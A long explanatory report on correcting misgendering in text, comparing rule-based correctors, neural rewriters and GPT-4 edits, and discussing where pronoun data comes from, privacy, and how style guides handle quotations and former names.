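Draelos does give an error estimate, but for novels and only for swaps between *he* and *she*. After running the software on *Gatsby*, Draelos read the full text, checked the automatic log, and made 42 corrections in 3,407 sentences, or 1.2%. The paper gives 1.0% because it divides by the number of gendered words instead of sentences. Some corrections did not involve grammar, such as moving a spot of shaving foam from a character's cheek to her ankle. The rate for *Pride and Prejudice* was only 0.2%, but Draelos read only selected excerpts of that book, so the software may have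 made errors that nobody found.

Generating text from templates avoids the need to replace pronouns. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) uses sentence templates to create biographies of invented people. One of its five templates for a date of birth says that the person celebrates a birthday and has a slot marked "possessive pronoun"; the other four contain no pronoun. Because the slot specifies the grammatical form, the program only has to look up the person's pronoun in that form. An organisation that produces hundreds of similar staff profiles could do the same, with a second slot for verbs such as "is" or "are". The program would never have to determine whether *her* was a possessive or an object, though the profiles would be more repetitive than a model's text.

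### When to use a corrector

Automatic replacement is reasonably safe under five conditions:

- The text mentions only one person, so every pronoun in the wrong set refers to them.
- The draft uses one known wrong set, such as *she* for someone who uses *they*. Replacing *they* is riskier because it may refer to a group.
- The text contains no quotations or titles of works.
- It is short enough for someone to read in full.
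- Someone does read it before publication.

The first condition is hard to check automatically. Sun and colleagues selected sentences about one person by excluding any that contained both masculine and feminine pronouns. Sam's draft is about two people but would pass this test because it contains only feminine pronouns. The researchers warn against using their model on text that has not been selected to include only one person. A better test would also look for a second name or a word such as *sister*, and send any draft that contains either to an editor.

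Within these limits, regular expressions are practical because they are cheap and fast and can run on an organisation's own computer. A draft about someone's gender or former name therefore need not go to another company. The rule-based part of Draelos's software processed a novel in less than five minutes, while the language model that chose between forms such as *him* and *his* took a few hours because the provider limited the number of requests.

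Rules also give the same result every time, so they are easy to test. An organisation can keep a file of difficult sentences with their correct versions and run the corrector on it after every change to the rules. The test would immediately show if a new rule for *her* fixed "call her demanding" but broke "her demanding job".

A corrector can change only the words its rules cover, and it can record each change. Draelos therefore says the software cannot wrongly alter a word without gender. It can still wrongly change a listed word that refers to someone else, like the *she* in "Ana says she is proud". But the log for Sam's draft would show only five pronoun changes, each in its sentence, and an editor who knew the sisters could check them in less than a minute.

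## Does a language model correct text better than rules do?

Phrases such as "her students call her demanding" are hard to correct with rules because the right replacement for *her* depends on the rest of the sentence. A language model takes the whole sentence into account. *MisgenderMender* compared the two methods directly and found that GPT-4 corrected more misgendering than rules did and made fewer unnecessary changes. But a model can change any word in a text, so it can also make mistakes that don't involve pronouns.

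### Rewriters that learned from rules

Before chatbots were common, researchers trained small neural networks to replace gendered words in English. A network of this kind, called a neural rewriter, takes a sentence as input and produces a new version of it, much as a translation system does. It needs a large number of sentence pairs to learn from, and hardly any existed. Sun and colleagues therefore used their rule-based program to make them:

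1. They took 100 million sentences from Wikipedia and kept the 15 million that contained either masculine or feminine pronouns, but not both.
2. The program rewrote each sentence with singular *they*, producing pairs such as "She sings" and "They sing".
3. The researchers added sentences that needed no change, so that the network would learn to leave such sentences alone. They also added copies with *he* and *she* swapped.
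4. They trained the network to turn the first sentence of each pair into the second.

Vanmassenhove and colleagues did much the same with 2.26 million sentences from Reddit. The table shows word error rates in per cent, with Sun and colleagues' results in the first row and Vanmassenhove and colleagues' in the rest.

| Test sentences | Unedited | Rules | Neural rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 from five sources, including Twitter and news | 12.40 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
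| 3,167 constructed sentences | 8.76 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| 500 film and TV subtitles | 14.09 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| 500 Reddit sentences | 11.02 | 0.52 | 0.02 |

In the last three rows, the network did better than the rules that had produced its training data. It made 6 errors in the Reddit sentences, compared with 43 for the rules, and all 6 involved spaces or unusual characters. The network probably did better because the rules' mistakes were irregular. If the rules get most verbs of a certain kind right and a few wrong, the network mainly learns the correct pattern.

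The network that Sun and colleagues trained also corrected "She sings in the shower and dances in the dark", which their rules had gotten wrong. Its overall error rate was still higher than that of the rules, but nearly half of its mistakes involved spaces, emojis and other symbols. In one headline, for example, it ran two words together as "theirjob". It had learned from tidy Wikipedia text, but the test included tweets.

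Amrhein, Schottmann and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Biased Models to De-bias Text*, reversed the procedure. They collected sentences in which people had already used neutral words, and used rules to replace those words with gendered ones. Any mistakes the rules made were therefore in the network's input, and its target was always text that a person had written. Their rewriter matched the earlier ones, with error rates of at most 0.43%.

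Like the rules, all these rewriters use *they* for everyone, so a low error rate means only that the output is close to a fully neutral version of the sentence. Vanmassenhove and colleagues left the task of rewriting text for individual people to future work.

### GPT-4 against a rule-based editor

*MisgenderMender* tested how well GPT-4 could correct text to match each person's stated pronouns. The test used the 263 model-written texts in which paid workers had found misgendering. The prompt gave GPT-4 the person's details and an instruction to "re-write the sentence with minimal changes so that misgendering is corrected", but no examples. GPT-4 edited biographies one sentence at a time, with the preceding sentences as context.

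The rule-based editor used tables to replace former names, pronouns and gendered nouns that did not fit the person. It used a grammar-analysis program to choose between forms such as *them* and *their* and to find the verbs that had to change. It did not check whom a word referred to.

Three workers judged each edit. The paper reports percentages, from which the counts in the table follow.

| Editor | Misgendering corrected | Misgendering remained | Unnecessary edits |
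|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 255 texts (97.0%) | 8 texts | 12 texts (4.6%) |
| Rules | 207 texts (78.7%) | 56 texts | 74 texts (28.1%) |

The rule-based editor was a weak baseline. In a sentence about a trans man and his mother, it would have changed the mother's pronouns too. An editor that first used a coreference program might have made fewer unnecessary changes.

The comparison also favours GPT-4 because people had already found the texts that needed correcting. In the study's detection test, GPT-4 found only 80.6% of them. If it corrected 97% of those, it would correct about 78% of all the misgendering texts, close to the rules' 78.7%. The rules need no separate detector because they leave a text unchanged if it contains no word from their tables, so their figure already counts the errors they missed as failures.

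GPT-4 would probably still do less damage to correct texts than the rule-based editor. In the detection test, it wrongly flagged far fewer texts than the word list did, and the rule-based editor would change a word in nearly every text that the list flagged. Having GPT-4 edit every text without detection first might correct more errors, but the study did not measure how often it would spoil a correct text.

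Most of the edits involved a single sentence, and nobody in the collection used a neopronoun. The results therefore provide little evidence about correcting *she* to *xe* throughout a long biography. Current models would probably make fewer mistakes than GPT-4.

### Mistakes that change the facts

The rule-based editor typically went wrong by replacing a word that should have stayed. In one sentence about Andreja Pejić, this reversed the writer's opinion of her. GPT-4 corrected only the former name in that sentence.

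GPT-4 made fewer mistakes than the rules did, but they were less predictable. One sentence about the former athlete Andreas Krieger, who uses *he*, described a "feminine figure" in Krieger's art and the "unique qualities of women". GPT-4 changed the pronoun and made the figure masculine. It also turned the art into Krieger's "story" and the qualities of women into "his unique journey", so the new sentence reads smoothly but has a different meaning.

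In a text about the actor Elliot Page, GPT-4 changed *she* to *he* in the sentence about a missionary born in 1846 and added a sentence about Page's bond with Jennifer Garner, "their on-screen mother" in the film *Juno*. The published example leaves out the context, so GPT-4 may have rewritten an earlier sentence from the biography rather than invented this one. Either way, the added sentence did not belong there, and it is wrong about the film, in which Garner plays a woman who hopes to adopt the baby of Page's character.

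The changed pronoun did more harm than the extra sentence. The original *she* may well have referred to another person, but the edited text says that Page was born in 1846 and worked in China. The workers marked the edit as unnecessary but still counted the misgendering as corrected, so the 97% includes at least one text that became less accurate.

An edit can also change the meaning while keeping every fact about the person's career. *Evaluating Gender Bias in the Translation of Gender-Neutral Languages into English* reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo turned "She saw her play baseball" into "They saw themselves play baseball". An editor who had not seen the original would have no reason to suspect the new sentence. The model made this kind of mistake 20 times without examples in the prompt and 4 times with them.

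### Nouns that a model changes on its own

People often ask a chatbot to improve a text but don't mention pronouns in the request. Watson, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing values about gendered language reform in LLMs’ revisions*, studied what happens to nouns such as *fireman* in such revisions. They took 527 sentences from personal web pages and made three versions of each, for example with *fireman*, *firewoman* and *firefighter*. They then had GPT-4o and three smaller open models revise every version.

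Some prompts only used a pronoun for the page's writer ("My friend is writing his 'About Me' page"). Others declared the writer's pronouns ("My friend who uses he/him pronouns") or stated the writer's gender. With all the combinations, each model received 14,229 prompts.

All four models replaced gendered nouns more often than neutral ones, usually with neutral wording. For people who were nonbinary or used *they*, the replacement was almost always neutral. For women and men, the models sometimes used a noun that matched the person's gender, such as *firewoman* for a woman the text had called a *fireman*.

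Models were more likely to change a noun when the prompt declared the pronoun than when it merely used it. In the researchers' regression, declaring the pronoun multiplied the odds of a change by about 11 for GPT-4o (a log-odds coefficient of 2.40) and by about 2.6 for the other models (a coefficient of about 0.95). In one example, a model left *fireman* alone when the prompt only used the friend's pronoun, but changed it to *firefighter* when the prompt declared the same pronoun.

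An editing prompt for Sam Ortiz should therefore state that Sam uses *they*, since a *their* in the text may not be enough to make the model change "businesswoman". But replacing gendered words can cause trouble for other people. A trans man may call himself a fireman because he wants the text to show his gender, and replacing the word removes that sign. The researchers call this degendering when it serves to avoid acknowledging a trans person's gender.

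The models' explanations for their changes don't reliably predict what they will change next. A model replaced *outdoorsperson* to sound more "natural" in one case, and *outdoorsman* to be more "inclusive" in another. In the earlier study by Watson and colleagues, requests for "correct" or "natural" English made models use *they* less, which is another reason to ask for a specific correction instead of a general improvement.

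### German, Portuguese and Italian

Because German nouns and articles carry gender too, a rewriter must first establish which nouns refer to people. *Leiter*, for example, can mean a leader or a ladder. Amrhein and colleagues avoided writing rules for all this by making use of the bias in translation software:

1. They used regular expressions to collect German sentences that already contained inclusive forms, such as nouns with an asterisk.
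2. They translated the sentences into English, which seldom marks gender in nouns, and back into German. In a sample of 100 sentences, about 90% of the inclusive forms came back as masculine ones.
3. They trained a network to turn the masculine version back into the original.

This produced 8.8 million sentence pairs. The researchers then added more examples with singular nouns and with feminine forms, which were rare in the first set.

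In *A Rewriting Approach for Gender Inclusivity in Portuguese*, Veloso, Coheur and Ribeiro (2023) used the older method of training a network on sentences rewritten by rules. Their system uses the neopronoun *elu* and neutral endings, so "João é bonito" ("João is pretty") becomes "João é bonite". The next table compares word error rates (in per cent) for both languages.

| Language | Unedited | Rules | Neural rewriter |
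|---|---|---|---|
| German | 20.56 | 15.01 | 13.18 |
| Portuguese | 18.63 | 6.62 | 7.47 |

In English, both methods removed more than 90% of the original error, but the German rewriter removed only about a third. The German rules, an existing system by Diesner-Mayer and Seidel, did well on some masculine forms, with an error rate as low as 7.81%. On some feminine forms the rate reached 22.22%, which was worse than leaving the text alone.

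Readers may still prefer a flawed rewrite to none. Amrhein and colleagues asked 294 volunteers to rate how gender-fair six paragraphs were, from 1 to 5. The originals averaged 1.79, the rewriter's versions 2.93 and a human editor's versions 3.98. When asked, 68% disagreed that they would rather have an error-free text without inclusive wording than an inclusive one with mistakes. The researchers recruited the volunteers through groups that oppose gender discrimination, so the answers do not represent German speakers in general.

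The German rewriter also uses inclusive forms for named people whose gender is stated in the text. Amrhein and colleagues defend this by arguing that the text may have misgendered these people. But if a woman uses *sie* and the text already refers to her that way, the rewriter introduces an error.

The Portuguese examples show how hard it is to identify the adjectives that describe a person. The rules changed "Bom dia, senhora" ("Good morning, madam") to "Boe dia, senhore", giving the word for "good" a neutral ending although it describes the morning. The network made a similar mistake in a sentence about a person standing in the coldest part of a complex. It left the word for "standing" masculine and put the neutral ending on the word for "cold". The rules got that sentence right. The rules also replaced the words for "mother" and "father" with *parente*, which means "relative".

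Some of the measured error reflects disagreement about what is correct. Other Portuguese proposals use *ile*, *ilu* or *éle* instead of *elu*. Even with a shared guide to the *elu* system, annotators produced identical versions of only 82 of 100 sampled sentences.

Newer studies have tested models that follow prompts. Mainardi, Garcea and Barrón-Cedeño (2025), in *Fine-Tuning vs Prompting Techniques for Gender-Fair Rewriting of Machine Translations*, had models rewrite Italian with the neutral ending *ə*, as in *scrittorə* ("writer"). Small models performed well after training on only about 2,000 sentence pairs. Among the prompted models, which needed worked examples, chat models such as Llama 3.1 8B did best. The researchers also measured how often a model put the neutral ending on the wrong word, which an overall error rate can hide.

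In German, a correct neutral noun may not keep the rest of the text neutral. *Adapting Psycholinguistic Research for LLMs* (Bartl, 2025) examined the words models used to refer back to people. In English, the models generally kept to the gender expressed earlier, but in German their bias towards masculine forms overrode every neutral wording tested. An editor of German text should therefore check later references to a person as well as the first.

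### Checking a model's edits with a program

Rules and models have different weaknesses, so it makes sense to combine them. The following design is a proposal, which none of these studies tested as a whole:

1. A language model receives the draft and everyone's stated pronouns, and returns a corrected version.
2. A program compares the two versions word by word and lists every difference.
3. It accepts a difference only if a table permits it. For Sam, the table would allow *she* to become *they*, *has* to become *have* after a changed pronoun, and *businesswoman* to become *engineer*.
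4. It searches the new version for any remaining *she* or *her*.
5. A person reviews every rejected change and every remaining word that might refer to Sam.

The table applies this check to mistakes described earlier, assuming that the permitted changes fit the person in each case.

| Edit | Result of the check | Is the result right? |
|---|---|---|
| "She has led" becomes "They have led" | Accepted | Yes, if *she* meant Sam |
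| Krieger's art becomes Krieger's story | Rejected | Yes |
| A new sentence appears about Page and *Juno* | Rejected | Yes |
| "saw her" becomes "saw themselves" | Rejected | Yes |
| "think of Andreja Pejić as a man" becomes "as a woman" | Accepted | No, it reverses the writer's opinion |
| "Ana says she is proud" becomes "Ana says they are proud" | Accepted | No, Ana is the proud one |

The check stops a model from rewriting freely, but it doesn't establish whether a permitted change was right in context. A person should also read any draft that mentions anyone besides the subject or reports an opinion about the subject's gender, even if the program accepts every edit.

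The program has to compare individual words because an overall score would miss small changes. Li and colleagues scored pronoun changes with a measure that *PRISM-Δ* (2026), another paper on making models follow highlighted instructions, also uses. On this measure, a model that changed every pronoun in a biography with 100 other words would still score 99% if it also turned "art" into "story". The list of permitted and forbidden changes by Kotek and colleagues would be a better starting point with a stricter rule on neutral pronouns for people who have asked for different pronouns.

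Researchers have tested related designs, including Draelos's software for novels. In *GeNRe*, Doyen and Todirascu (2025) replaced French masculine plurals with collective nouns, such as *soldats* ("soldiers") with *armée* ("army"). When they gave Claude 3 Opus their dictionary of 315 such pairs, its results came close to those of their rule-based system. The task concerned groups rather than anyone's stated pronouns, but the result suggests that a list of approved words can both guide a model and check its output afterwards.

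Not everyone such a tool is meant to help wants it to change text automatically. *MisgenderMender* includes a survey of 33 gender-diverse people in the United States. More than three quarters wanted software to detect misgendering, and about two thirds wanted automatic correction in biographies, news articles and AI-generated text. Only half wanted automatic correction on social media, where some worried about free speech or about corrections making hostile writers look like allies. Some respondents wanted only detection, so they could interpret the original wording themselves. Others suggested a writing assistant that proposes corrections as the user types and leaves the final decision to the writer.

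## Where do the pronouns come from, and what should a system do without them?

Prompts and correctors both need a record of the person's pronouns, and if the record is wrong, a reliable tool makes the text worse. If a profile lists *she* for Robin Hale, who uses *they*, a good corrector will change every correct *they* in Robin's biography to *she*. Robin is the best source for Robin's pronouns, but many systems rely on an account profile, a public database, a guess from the name or whoever asks for the text.

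### Asking the person, or relying on the prompt

The Trans Journalists Association tells reporters to ask people directly for their pronouns, because police reports, public documents and relatives can identify someone wrongly. The Associated Press (AP), whose style many American newsrooms follow, also considers asking acceptable and often advisable, according to Forward Kentucky's *AP Stylebook has a new section on gender terminology*.

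A person's answer about their pronouns can go out of date, and it may apply only to the setting where they gave it. "Which pronouns should the conference programme use?" is therefore a better question than "What are your pronouns?" It also settles what to print for someone who would otherwise answer "he/they". The Trans Journalists Association says "any" generally means that *he*, *she* and *they* are all acceptable, so a system should not treat it as a request for *xe*.

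Pronouns in a user's prompt are second-hand information. A conference organiser who types "Robin uses she/her" may have asked Robin last week or may be remembering a colleague from ten years ago, and the model cannot tell which.

The prompt may also include an older text about the person. Kotek and colleagues, in their test of rewriting, accepted any pronoun that matched the gender cues in the source. This is a sensible way to check whether a model has changed something. But an article from 2015 may use *he* for a woman who has since transitioned, and a faithful summary would misgender her.

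### Workplace profiles

In Microsoft 365, employees can add pronouns to their profiles if their organisation has turned the feature on. Copilot then uses those pronouns when it writes about them, for example in a meeting recap. Microsoft (2025) gives July 2025 as the release date for this use in Copilot. The pronoun field takes up to 60 characters of free text, which is enough for all five forms of *xe*, or for "they/them, but she/her in print", which a model would have to interpret correctly.

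Everyone in an organisation, including people with guest accounts, can see the pronoun entry in a Microsoft 365 profile, and Microsoft offers no way to hide it from only some of them. Someone who uses *they* with their team but not with a client who has a guest account must choose one entry for both. Microsoft says the entry does not appear outside Microsoft 365, but people can put Copilot's text into emails, so a recipient elsewhere may still learn which pronoun it contained.

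A change to the profile usually reaches Copilot within minutes, though in rare cases it takes days. Copilot does not correct text it has already written, so old recaps keep the old pronoun.

Microsoft says that the pronoun field should be optional and that nobody should assign pronouns to another person. An organisation that filled the field from its personnel records would break that rule, and could also reveal information that an employee had shared only with the personnel department.

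Google Workspace has a similar field. If an administrator turns it on, Google shows a person's pronouns next to their contact details in products such as Gmail, Docs and Meet. But software that writes meeting summaries may not use the pronouns colleagues see, as some Zoom customers discovered.

On Zoom's user forum, sandrineg (2023), in *Pronouns in Zoom AI Companion Meeting Summary*, complained that the company's AI assistant was using incorrect pronouns. Zoom's staff have since given conflicting accounts of how it works:

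- In December 2023, an employee wrote that summaries would use the pronouns in a participant's profile, and *they* for anyone who had not given any or had not signed in.
- In June 2024, replying to ivy1 (2024), in *AI companion misgendering attendees*, a community manager wrote that summaries should use the profile, but that the language model would choose a pronoun for anyone who had not provided one.
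- In December 2025, replying to CharlieW (2025), in *Pronouns still incorrect*, an employee wrote that the assistant did not automatically apply saved pronouns. The suggested workaround was to put pronouns in the display name and check each summary before sharing it.

Users were still reporting wrong pronouns in January and February 2026. In one earlier case, the summaries misgendered a chief executive who goes by Ray, although her profile said "She/Her". The assistant may have relied on her name over her profile, as models in the 2023 gap test often relied on names over stated pronouns. Forum complaints don't establish how common such errors are, but Georgetown University's *FAQ (Zoom AI Companion)* also describes the assistant's handling of pronouns as unreliable.

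According to The New School's *How to Use Meeting Summary with AI Companion*, the model chooses the pronoun even for people who saved their pronouns but decided not to share them in the meeting.

### Public databases

For the profiles in *MisgenderMender*, the researchers took the pronouns of 30 public figures from Wikidata, an open database linked to Wikipedia. If Wikidata had none, they used the pronouns in the person's Wikipedia biography. They worked out the rest by rule:

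- People who use *she* got feminine nouns, people who use *he* got masculine ones, and people who use *they* got neutral ones.
- If a person's birth name differed from their current name, the birth name became their deadname.

Both rules can fail. A nonbinary person who uses *she* may not want to be called a woman. The second rule recorded a deadname for Lil Uzi Vert, but that is a stage name, and performers often keep using their original name in private. The profiles also leave out any changes since the researchers collected them.

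Copying errors are another risk. One profile in the paper correctly gives masculine and neutral terms for Elliot Page, but two later tables list his terms as feminine. The same mistake appears for Buck Angel, a trans man. GPT-4's explanations refer to masculine terms for both men, so the errors are probably only in the printed tables. A corrector that used those tables would misgender both men.

Social media profiles seem to come from the person they describe, but the Trans Journalists Association warns that they can be outdated, incomplete or false. Some contain joke pronouns, such as "Prosecute/Fauci", which a program might copy into a pronoun field.

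### Guesses from names

Several Zoom users wanted the assistant to guess people's pronouns. One argued that a name is enough to identify 99.9% of people as male or female, and that anyone else could change their settings.

In *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (2024), Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues review the research on guessing gender from names and consider such guesses unacceptable for real people. They cite a study by Lockhart and colleagues, who checked tools that infer gender or race from names against how nearly 20,000 social science authors described themselves. The tools' overall error rates ranged from 4.6% to 86%.

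The errors also affect some groups much more than others. Most tools for guessing gender offer only "male" and "female", so they are wrong about nonbinary people almost every time. For a name with no data, a tool can maximise its accuracy by guessing the larger group. If that group is men, it is right about every man and wrong about everyone else. Similarly, if 60% of people called Miaoran are women and the tool labels all of them female, it is wrong about the other 40%.

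The gender a name suggests also depends on where the person comes from. Andrea is usually a boy's name in Italy and a girl's name in Germany. Many Chinese names carry no gender association once they are written in the Latin alphabet. In one study that Gautam and colleagues cite, half of the gender-nonconforming people who had changed their name had picked a gender-neutral one.

An organisation cannot take its own error rate from Lockhart and colleagues' study, because most of the participants lived in the United States and the result may not hold for staff in India. It could measure the rate only by asking its staff, which would remove the need to guess.

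The Zoom users are right that a guess would usually be correct, and that *she* reads more naturally than *they* for a Maria who uses *she*. But the wrong guesses would repeatedly affect the same people, in the summary of every meeting they attend.

### Privacy and consent

Asking people for their pronouns avoids guesswork but creates a record that someone could misuse. Some of the 33 respondents to the *MisgenderMender* survey feared that such a database could out people as transgender or nonbinary, or help someone target them. They also feared that faulty software would censor writing about gender-diverse people.

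Some thought the idea unworkable because any database would impose fixed categories on something that changes. Others asked for flexibility. A person might want a neopronoun in LGBTQ+ spaces and *they* elsewhere, or want software to correct misgendering in academic citations but not in job applications, where a corrected pronoun could reveal to an employer that the applicant is transgender.

The survey is too small to show how common these views are. Support for automatic correction fell from two thirds to half on social media, a difference of five or six people. Even in a random sample of 33, a result of two thirds would have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points, and this sample was not random. The researchers recruited through social media and two groups, Queer in AI and the International Society of Non-binary Scientists. Still, a single on/off switch is inadequate if even one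 person has a good reason to treat citations and job applications differently.

The respondents also differ from the people a general tool would write about. Of the 33 respondents, 31 used *they*, 14 used *she*, three used neopronouns and only two used *he*. Some used more than one set. One suggestion was that language models fall back on names or *they* when necessary. People who use only *he* or only *she* might like that idea less, and the survey included few of them.

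The researchers say that any real system should get informed consent, store the data securely and let people withdraw. A record that follows those principles could be short:

```
name:      Robin Hale
pronouns:  they, them, their, theirs, themself
source:    Robin Hale, 12 November 2026
use for:   conference programme and website
```

The date shows when it may be time to ask again, and the last line keeps the pronouns out of settings that Robin has not agreed to. Robin's gender identity is left out because the programme does not need it.

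Former names are harder to leave out. A program can find a deadname in a draft only if it has the deadname on file, so protecting someone this way means storing information that could harm them if it leaked. That person should decide whether the protection is worth the risk. If they agree, the name can be stored only in the checking program, so that the model that writes the text never receives it.

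### When nobody knows the pronouns

Suppose the organiser has only Robin's CV, which contains no pronouns. There are four reasonable options.

| Option | Example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | "Which pronouns should the programme use?" | Delay, and pressure on someone who would rather not say |
| Singular *they* | "Robin Hale is a chemist. They work in Leeds." | Wrong for someone who uses only *he*, *she* or a neopronoun; may read as a plural |
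| Name alone | "Robin Hale is a chemist. Hale works in Leeds." | Noticeable repetition in a longer text |
| Rewording | "Robin Hale is a chemist in Leeds." | Takes skill, especially in a longer text |

Style guides increasingly accept singular *they*. The 18th edition of the Chicago Manual of Style allows it even in formal writing for someone whose gender is unknown or irrelevant, according to a statement quoted in *Announcing The Chicago Manual of Style, 18th Edition*. The Trans Journalists Association notes that some publications use *they* for an unknown person, while others reword sentences to avoid pronouns. It accepts such rewording only when nobody can determine the right pronoun, not as a way to avoid using a transgender person's pronouns.

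The Chicago Manual of Style's *Pronouns* separates the generic *they*, for a person of unspecified gender, from the specific *they*, for someone who does not identify with *he* or *she*. Readers of a conference programme can't tell which one the writer meant. If the programme calls one speaker, Robin, *they* and all the others *he* or *she*, readers may conclude that Robin is nonbinary.

This is a particular problem for a transgender woman who leaves her profile blank for safety. If Copilot writes *they* for her and *she* for the women who filled in the field, the difference may draw the attention she was trying to avoid. Copilot would avoid this by using her name instead of a pronoun.

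Names also work better in meeting summaries. "They will send the contract on Friday" could mean one person or the whole team, and some Zoom users complained about this kind of confusion. "Hale will send the contract on Friday" is clear, and few readers expect elegant prose in a list of tasks. Repeating a name would be more distracting in a biography of several hundred words, so it is worth delaying publication to ask Robin which pronouns to use. If Robin doesn't reply in time, a short biography without pronouns is safer than a long one with guessed pronouns.

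### When the user and the subject disagree

Suppose the organiser's prompt says to use *she*, but Robin's registration form says *they*. Most style guides would favour the form, with exceptions:

- **Chicago:** Writers should respect a person's stated pronoun, as CMOS Shop Talk's *Chicago Style for the Singular They* (2017) explains.
- **BBC:** Journalists should generally use the pronoun a person prefers, unless there are editorial reasons not to, according to Press Gazette.
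- **AP:** The agency uses *they* "as much as possible" for people who use it, in wording quoted by Missouri State University (2022). But Stevens Institute of Technology's *4.0 Inclusive Language Resources*, which refers readers to the AP Stylebook, rules out neopronouns such as *xe* because general audiences do not recognise them.
- **Trans Journalists Association:** Reporters should use neopronouns too, if necessary with a short explanation, such as "Taylor, who uses ze/hir pronouns".

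The guides also differ on whether to explain *they*. The Trans Journalists Association sees no need to, but according to the BBC guidance quoted in PinkNews' *BBC denies telling staff to describe trans women as ‘biological males’* (2025), an explanation may be necessary for clarity. A model's input therefore needs to include the house style as well as the person's pronouns.

For Robin's biography, the system should point out the conflict before it writes anything. The organiser may be wrong, or may know that Robin has asked for *she* in print. But the warning could reveal private information, so the system should mention the form only to someone allowed to see it.

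If the organiser knows that Robin uses *they* and still insists on *she*, the wider dispute about pronouns applies, and the developer has to decide whose wishes come first. Using only Robin's name would at least avoid misgendering them, though Robin may notice that the other speakers have pronouns. If the organiser is instead writing a personal email and only wants help with spelling, the software can flag the pronoun but should leave any change to the organiser.

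Court reports need an editor's judgement because a general instruction in a prompt cannot settle the questions each case raises. IPSO, a British press regulator, tells editors to consider how the court identifies a transgender defendant, including the pronouns that officials and witnesses use, and whether the person's gender identity is relevant to the allegations.

### Events before a transition

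Style guides differ on former names. The University of Wisconsin–Madison allows a former name if it is relevant to the story, whereas the Trans Journalists Association requires the person's express permission. A biography generator cannot reliably judge relevance and usually lacks the person's permission, so it should leave former names out unless an editor adds one.

The Trans Journalists Association tells newsrooms to update the name or pronouns in a published story if the person has changed them and asks for the update, but not on their own initiative. The newsroom should add at most a brief note that the references have changed. If the story was wrong when it was published, the association says to correct it as soon as possible, without repeating the error in the correction. A newsroom can tell these two cases apart only if it knows which pronouns were right at the time, which is another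 reason to record dates with pronouns.

Changing the article may not be enough, because old names can remain in tags and image descriptions. A model later given this material could repeat an old name in a new summary.

### Quoted speech

The Trans Journalists Association advises against printing a quotation verbatim when it contains the wrong pronoun. It tells reporters to paraphrase or to put the correction in square brackets, which show readers that the wording has changed. Ana's remark about Sam Ortiz could then appear as "[They were] always going to build bridges".

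Sometimes misgendering is part of the news. In the association's example, a father disapproves of his transgender daughter, and the reporter adds that he referred to her "by a name and pronouns she no longer uses". Readers learn what he did without seeing the name. An automatic corrector that replaced his words without marking the change in brackets would make him sound more accepting than he was.

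People may also use an old name or pronoun for themselves when they talk about their past. The association allows reporters to print such a quotation if it adds something, the person has agreed, and readers can tell that the words are the person's own. A program can't detect that agreement unless someone has recorded it, so an editor has to check.
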